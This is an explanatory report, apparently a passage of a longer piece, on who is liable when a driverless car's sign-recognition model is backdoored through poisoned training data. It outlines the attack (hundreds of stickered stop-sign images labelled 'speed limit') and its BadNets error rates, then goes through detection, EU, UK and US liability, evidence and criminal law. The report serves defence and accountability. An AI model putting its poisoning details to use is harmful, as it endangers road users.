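(Both numbers are invented.) Even then, the assessor might not recognise the cause. If the car normally misreads one stop sign in 200, the assessor would expect about five errors in 1,000 signs, and a sixth would look like chance. If the trigger never occurs by accident, the probability of encountering it is zero however far the car drives.

An assessor could improve the odds of detecting a backdoor by testing marked signs or asking the developer for the results of a trigger search. Either would help more than extra kilometres of ordinary driving, and the safety-case approach allows such requests.

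Monitoring after approval depends on what the car records. The UN rules require a data storage system for automated driving, and draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs focuses on making its data retrievable, including the times when the driving system was switched on and off. These records can show that the system was driving when the car ran a stop sign, but without the camera images, investigators may be unable to tell whether the cause was a backdoor or an ordinary misreading.

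An audit of the dataset is more likely to detect the attack than a road test, because it does not depend on the trigger appearing. With access to the upload records and labels, an auditor could find a batch like the 392 mislabelled stop signs without knowing about the sticker.

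## Who is liable for a crash caused by poisoned data

Suppose a driverless car runs a stop sign that someone has put a sticker on, and injures a pedestrian. The car's sign-recognition model was trained partly on a public image dataset, to which a contributor had added 392 photographs of stop signs with the same sticker, labelled "speed limit". The pedestrian could seek compensation from the developer, the company that supplied or labelled the data, the dataset's host, the contributor, or the car's owner and insurer. The contributor is the most to blame but the least likely to pay, because the pedestrian may never be able to identify them.

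No court is known to have ruled on a case like this. Under general rules, the pedestrian's best claim in the European Union would be against the developer, and in Great Britain it would be against the insurer. In the United States, the result would depend more on the state and the jury.

### The new EU rules and their start date

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they took reasonable care. It replaces a 1985 directive that left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive counts software as a product, whether it runs in the car or on a remote server, and treats its developer as a manufacturer. If a carmaker buys a defective sign reader and builds it into a car, a pedestrian injured because of the defect can claim the full amount from either the carmaker or the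 sign reader's manufacturer.

The rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date from 9 December. Older cars stay under the 1985 rules unless a software update amounts to a "substantial modification", in which case the Directive treats the modified car as a new product from that moment. An older car that received the poisoned sign reader in a later update might therefore come under the new rules. Routine retraining might not count, because a substantial modification normally has to go beyond what the manufacturer foresaw in its first risk assessment.

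EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, but by late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Another twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken earlier steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, but Austria still had no government bill before parliament in early December, as Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

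A directive does not directly bind private companies, so in a country that misses the deadline, the pedestrian would have to rely on existing national law. The courts must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as they can. The pedestrian might also be able to sue the state for the delay.

### Proving a defect without proving the poisoning

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take safety-related cybersecurity requirements into account, and a vulnerability can itself be the defect. A breach of UN Regulation 155 would therefore count against the developer, but compliance would not be a complete defence.

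The developer could argue that no sign-recognition system is perfect and that an occasional missed sign is not a defect. This argument is weaker if the poisoned data created a backdoor, because a mark that human drivers ignore can then make the car miss the same sign on almost every approach.

The pedestrian normally has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them. Article 10 makes this easier by requiring courts to presume a defect or the causal link in certain situations.

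| What the pedestrian shows | What the court presumes | In the stop-sign case |
|---|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | Applies if the developer withholds logs or training records that the court requires |
| The car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | Possible if the developer left poisoning out of its risk assessment |
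| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury | Defect | Strong if the sign was clearly visible |
| The car is defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of injury | Causal link | Strong, because cars that fail to stop often hit people |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or link is likely | Defect, link or both | Available if the case depends on how the model works inside |

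The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that a branch hid the sign. To rely on the last one, the pedestrian does not have to explain the model's inner workings, or even prove that explaining them is difficult. The threshold may vary between countries, since Reed Smith found less demanding wording in the Finnish and Swedish proposals.

The pedestrian may not need to mention poisoning. If the developer brings it up, Article 13 prevents a court from reducing the developer's liability just because a third party also contributed to the harm, so the false labels and the sticker on the real sign would not reduce the compensation. A court could reduce it if the pedestrian was careless, for example by stepping into the road without looking.

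The Directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, allow a court to find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If courts treat a software version as a production series, one successful claim could help people injured by other cars running the same poisoned model.

### Training records as evidence

Once the pedestrian has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can require the developer to disclose relevant evidence. This could include a list of the datasets used to build the model, records of label checks, and the results of any search for triggers. If the existing records are hard to follow, the developer may have to compile a new document from them. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. It can also protect trade secrets, so the pedestrian's experts might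 see the sign images only under confidentiality rules.

The duty covers only evidence that the developer has. A company that never recorded where its images came from has no such records to hand over, and the Directive does not require anyone to keep them. A court might still presume a defect because the missing records make proof excessively difficult. The developer would then have little evidence to rebut the presumption, so keeping good records also protects the developer.

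The dataset's host probably holds the upload history, which could identify the contributor. The Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so the pedestrian's access to that history would depend on the country.

### Defences open to the developer

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence would fail if the backdoor was already in the model at that point. It would also fail if the backdoor arrived in a later update, because the developer controls its own updates.

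The developer would probably remain liable even if the owner ignored an update that removed the backdoor, because the car already had the defect when it was sold.

The *development risk defence*, also called the state-of-the-art defence, is more promising. It applies if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so the developer cannot rely on its own ignorance. Researchers described backdoored sign detectors in 2017 and published ways to find poisoned images a year later. A second annotator could have found most of the 392 false labels without special software.

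The defence would be stronger against a clean-label backdoor designed to evade known detectors. The court would have to decide whether the defence fails because researchers knew such attacks were possible, or only if a method existed that could reveal this particular one. The recitals refer to knowledge during the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product. A developer that can send updates keeps control, so a detection method published after the sale could weaken the defence.

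Countries may also restrict or abolish this defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

A contract cannot limit the developer's liability to the pedestrian, but the claim can expire. The pedestrian has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and the company responsible. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product went on sale, which could rule out claims over a backdoor that nobody triggers for years. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified car.

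### Is a dataset a component?

The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer that installed it. If the image set were a component, the pedestrian could sue its supplier under the same no-fault rules.

The Directive counts intangible items and raw materials as components if they are built into or connected to a product. A dataset is an intangible item, and people often call it the raw material of machine learning. A lawyer could also argue that the poisoned photographs became part of the car, because training turned the pattern in them into model parameters.

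The argument against including datasets is probably stronger. The photographs are not in the car, and the recitals exclude information and the content of digital files from the definition of a product. They make an exception for digital manufacturing files, such as the design for a 3D-printed part. A training set plays a somewhat similar role for a model, but the exception covers only files that control machinery to make a tangible item. Legislators could have added datasets to this exception if they had wanted to include them.

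A pretrained model is software, so it can clearly be a component. Its publisher would be liable to the pedestrian if it supplied the model commercially and the model made the car defective. The Directive exempts free and open-source software provided outside any commercial activity. If a university released a backdoored model on those terms and a developer built it into a sign reader, the developer alone would be liable under the Directive. A free model may still count as commercial if users have to provide personal data in exchange.

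The law treats live traffic data differently. The recitals give the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example of a *related service*, which is a component if the manufacturer controls or consents to its use in the product. If the car missed the stop sign because somebody had deleted it from the manufacturer's live map service, the manufacturer and the map provider could both be liable. The provider of a poisoned training set might escape no-fault liability for the same missed sign, even though the error in the data lasts longer.

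### Suppliers, hosts and their disclaimers

If a dataset is not a component, the pedestrian has to show that its supplier or host was at fault under national law. This means proving that it owed strangers a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and so caused the injury. A labelling company that knew its work would be used in driverless cars would struggle to argue that a road accident was unforeseeable. A university that published pictures for research could argue this more easily, especially if its licence forbade use in vehicles.

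A labelling company might also be liable for a dishonest employee, but courts hesitate to hold employers responsible for sabotage. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court ruled that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee who published the payroll data of almost 100,000 colleagues out of spite. The same reasoning might apply to a worker who deliberately mislabelled stop signs to harm the company. Many online labellers are independent contractors, and companies are usually not liable for what contractors do.

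Sites that host datasets have extra protection. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is generally not liable for illegal material users upload unless it knows about it and fails to remove or block it promptly. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act often protects online services from claims over what their users publish. Neither law was written with training data in mind. A company that selects the photographs, checks the labels and releases the dataset under its own name is less likely to qualify for these protections than a site that only stores an upload.

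Dataset licences usually offer the data "as is", with no promise that it is accurate or safe. This disclaimer can stop the developer from recovering its losses from the publisher, but it does not bind a pedestrian injured in the crash, who never accepted the licence. In Britain, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 also prevents businesses from using a contract or notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by their negligence.

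A disclaimer can still affect the pedestrian's claim indirectly. A developer who has been warned that nobody has vouched for the data will find it harder to argue that it reasonably relied on the publisher's checks. The publisher can also more easily argue that it expected users to check the data themselves.

Some licences go further and require the user to *indemnify* the publisher, or reimburse it if someone else sues. The pedestrian could still sue the publisher, but the developer would have to pay in the end. A manufacturer can also agree not to seek reimbursement from a small software supplier. The Directive allows this because the injured person can still claim in full from the manufacturer.

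### Design defects and criminals in American law

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. Under a common test, a product has a *design defect* if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. The pedestrian might propose a second label for every public image, a limit on images per contributor, or a map check at junctions. Some states instead use a test based on whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, which may suit a case about a clearly visible stop sign.

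The pedestrian could also sue for *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by its size, L. The company was negligent if it skipped the precaution although

B < P × L.

Suppose that labelling 100,000 public images a second time costs 50 cents each, or $50,000 in total, and that a crash like this one causes $5 million of harm. The precaution is worthwhile if it prevents at least a 1 per cent chance of such a crash. If the backdoor could cause ten such crashes across the fleet, a 0.1 per cent chance is enough. But nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability P, because there is no record of anyone poisoning a production vehicle's training data. The developer would cite this lack of incidents, and the pedestrian would cite the laboratory attacks and government warnings.

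The developer might then argue that the contributor's crime broke the causal chain. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a deliberate crime usually relieves a careless company of liability if the company merely created an opportunity for it and had no reason to expect it. The company stays liable if the risk of that crime was one of the reasons its conduct was careless. The main reason to screen contributed data for backdoors is that somebody might plant one, so a developer who should have screened would struggle to argue that it had no reason to expect the contributor's crime.

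In *Stahlecker v. Ford Motor Co.* (2003), a tyre failed and left a driver stranded, and a man then abducted and murdered her. Nebraska's supreme court held that the manufacturers were not liable, because the murder was not a foreseeable result of selling defective tyres. The stop-sign case differs because the crime causes harm through the defect itself.

The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* divided blame between the manufacturer and the driver. The driver was using Autopilot in a Model S when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. According to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible in August 2025. The jury awarded about $43 million in compensation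 against the company and $200 million in punitive damages.

Tesla appealed the verdict. On 9 July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn it or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would put the punitive damages at about $129 million and the total award at roughly $172 million.

The verdict shows that a jury may hold a manufacturer partly responsible even when a human driver was plainly careless. It does not concern poisoned data or sabotage and does not bind other juries.

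The division of blame matters because some states make each defendant pay only its own share. If the pedestrian's losses were $3 million and a jury assigned the developer a third of the blame, the developer would owe $1 million. The pedestrian would have to collect the rest from the other parties, possibly including a contributor whom nobody can identify. States differ on whether a jury may assign part of the blame to a criminal. Under the EU rules, the developer would owe the full $3 million.

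Florida law also lets a jury infer a defect from a malfunction in normal use, which can help people who cannot explain a technical failure. Rabb (2026), in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*, reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford after a modified Mustang exploded. A jury could similarly infer a defect when a car fails to stop at a visible stop sign, so the pedestrian might avoid a dispute about the training data.

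### Owners and insurers

In many European countries, the pedestrian would probably claim on the car's insurance before suing the developer. German law makes the keeper of a vehicle liable for most injuries it causes, even if the keeper did nothing wrong, and compulsory insurance covers that liability. The Directive lets an insurer that has taken over the pedestrian's rights bring the product liability claim. The injured person therefore gets paid sooner, and the final dispute may be between the insurer and the developer.

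Britain adopted a similar arrangement in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victims. They do not have to prove a defect or negligence, but their own carelessness can reduce the payment. Owners legally exempt from insurance, such as certain public bodies, must pay victims themselves.

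The Act covers only vehicles that the government recognises as self-driving. Until the main authorisation scheme starts, most claims will follow the ordinary rules, under which the pedestrian usually has to show that the driver was careless. A driver who relied on an assistance system to notice a stop sign was probably careless.

After paying, the insurer can claim against anyone who would have been liable to the pedestrian. It has only the rights the pedestrian had, so it has to prove a defect or negligence. Great Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 follows the old European directive and lacks the new presumptions, so a claim against the developer could be harder to prove there than in the EU. Northern Ireland has to adopt the new Directive, as CMS points out in *Transposition Time*, so the law will differ within the United Kingdom.

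Insurers could add the cost of failed claims to premiums. The owners of automated cars would then pay for crashes caused by poisoned data even though they did nothing wrong, unless insurers charge more for models whose developers cannot show how they screen their data.

### Proving which images caused the error

Unlike the pedestrian, an insurer or developer that wants to recover its money from a supplier must prove that particular images caused the error and that the supplier is responsible for them.

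The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspicious images. Training involves some randomness, so one run is not enough. Suppose an expert trains five models with the 392 photographs and five without them, and only the five with the photographs misread the stickered sign. If the photographs made no difference, the chance that all five failures would fall in that group is 1 in 252. That result would be strong evidence, but the test requires the original dataset and training settings, which the developer may have deleted. Retraining a large model ten times may also cost more than the claim is worth.

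A cheaper approach compares error rates. Some marks confuse even clean models, so the poisoning does not necessarily explain every error. If the poisoned model makes all the mistakes a clean one would, plus extra ones, then

share of errors due to poisoning = (poisoned model's error rate − clean model's error rate) / poisoned model's error rate.

In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show that the poisoning more likely than not caused the error, which generally means that it more than doubled the error rate. In the BadNets test with random false labels, the poisoned model misread 98.7 per cent of marked signs and the clean one 18.0 per cent. The poisoning therefore accounts for about 82 per cent of the poisoned model's errors on those signs, which would probably be enough. After retraining for Swedish signs, the error rates were 38.4 and 29.8 per cent, so the share falls to 22 per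 cent. A developer who had fine-tuned the backdoored American model might then lose its claim against the publisher, unless it had better evidence about the particular sign.

Liability is harder to assign when several people poison the same dataset. Suppose two people independently add 250 images each with the same trigger, and 250 are enough to create the backdoor. Each person could argue that the crash would have happened without their images. Courts in many places hold both liable in such cases, because otherwise the victim would have no claim against either. If the backdoor needs 400 images, the crash would not have happened without both batches, so each is a cause in the ordinary sense.

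### Criminal charges against the contributor

A contributor who deliberately planted the backdoor could face criminal charges and a claim for damages. Home or liability insurance would rarely cover damages from a deliberate act. Honest labelling mistakes, which are common in driving datasets, would not normally be a crime. Hundreds of images with the same sticker and the same false label would be good evidence of intent.

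In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits knowingly sending information to a computer and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorisation. "Damage" includes impairing the integrity of data. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts intended to make data unreliable. A related offence carries up to life imprisonment when such an act causes serious injury or creates a significant risk of it.

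The contributor could reply that the dataset's operators invited the public to upload pictures. An English court rejected a similar argument in 2006, holding that a company's willingness to receive emails did not cover about five million messages sent to disrupt its server. Permission to upload pictures would probably not cover sabotage either, particularly if the terms of use require genuine pictures and accurate labels.

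Prosecutors could also charge an offence for the injury itself, but they would have to prove the contributor's state of mind about it. Someone who also put the sticker on the real sign plainly expected a car to misread it, but someone who altered a research dataset as a prank may not have known that any car would use it. Prosecutors would also have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the poisoning caused the error, so an 82 per cent chance would not be enough. They could instead charge only the interference with the data, which would not require proof of what caused the crash.

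### Should the developer pay for everything?

Supporters of strict developer liability can point out that the developer chose to train on public data and profits from the car. Unlike the pedestrian, the developer can screen the images, test the model, withdraw a faulty version and spread the cost of accidents over every car it sells. The Directive uses similar reasoning in its recitals, which describe liability without fault as the only adequate way to share out the risks of modern technology.

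Critics can reply that strict liability makes a developer pay even for attacks that no reasonable check would have caught. This would hurt small developers most, because they depend more on public data than companies with their own fleets do. One backdoor can also affect every car that runs the same model, so an insurer could face many claims at once. A Florida bill to limit manufacturers' liability for advanced driving systems stalled in committee in March 2026, according to 快科技, but its sponsor could reintroduce it.

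The best argument for sharing the cost is that suppliers and hosts are sometimes better placed to stop the attack. A host can see which account uploaded each picture, and a labelling company can check its own staff. If 20 developers each spend $50,000 labelling the same dataset a second time, they spend $1 million in total. The host could do this once for $50,000, but it has little reason to if developers always bear the loss.

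Making every dataset host liable might lead universities and volunteer projects to stop publishing datasets, because a single injury claim could exceed their budget. An injured pedestrian would also face more defendants, each blaming the others.

European politicians still disagree about AI liability, which is part of this problem. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, and that the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and the Socialist member Brando Benifei discuss the gaps left by the withdrawal, including the difficulty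 of assigning responsibility along the AI supply chain.

Kokalari's answer does not help the pedestrian much, because the AI Act regulates companies but does not give injured people a right to compensation. The product liability rules already cover the claim against the developer, but in a claim against suppliers or hosts, the pedestrian may have to prove fault without the Directive's presumptions.

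A workable division of liability would have the developer compensate an injured pedestrian in full, then recover a share from commercial suppliers that skipped agreed checks. Contracts could specify those checks, such as two independent labels per image and a record of who made each one. Non-commercial hosts could be exempt unless they ignored a specific warning about a poisoned batch. This would give paid suppliers a reason to be careful without making the pedestrian wait while the companies argue over their shares.
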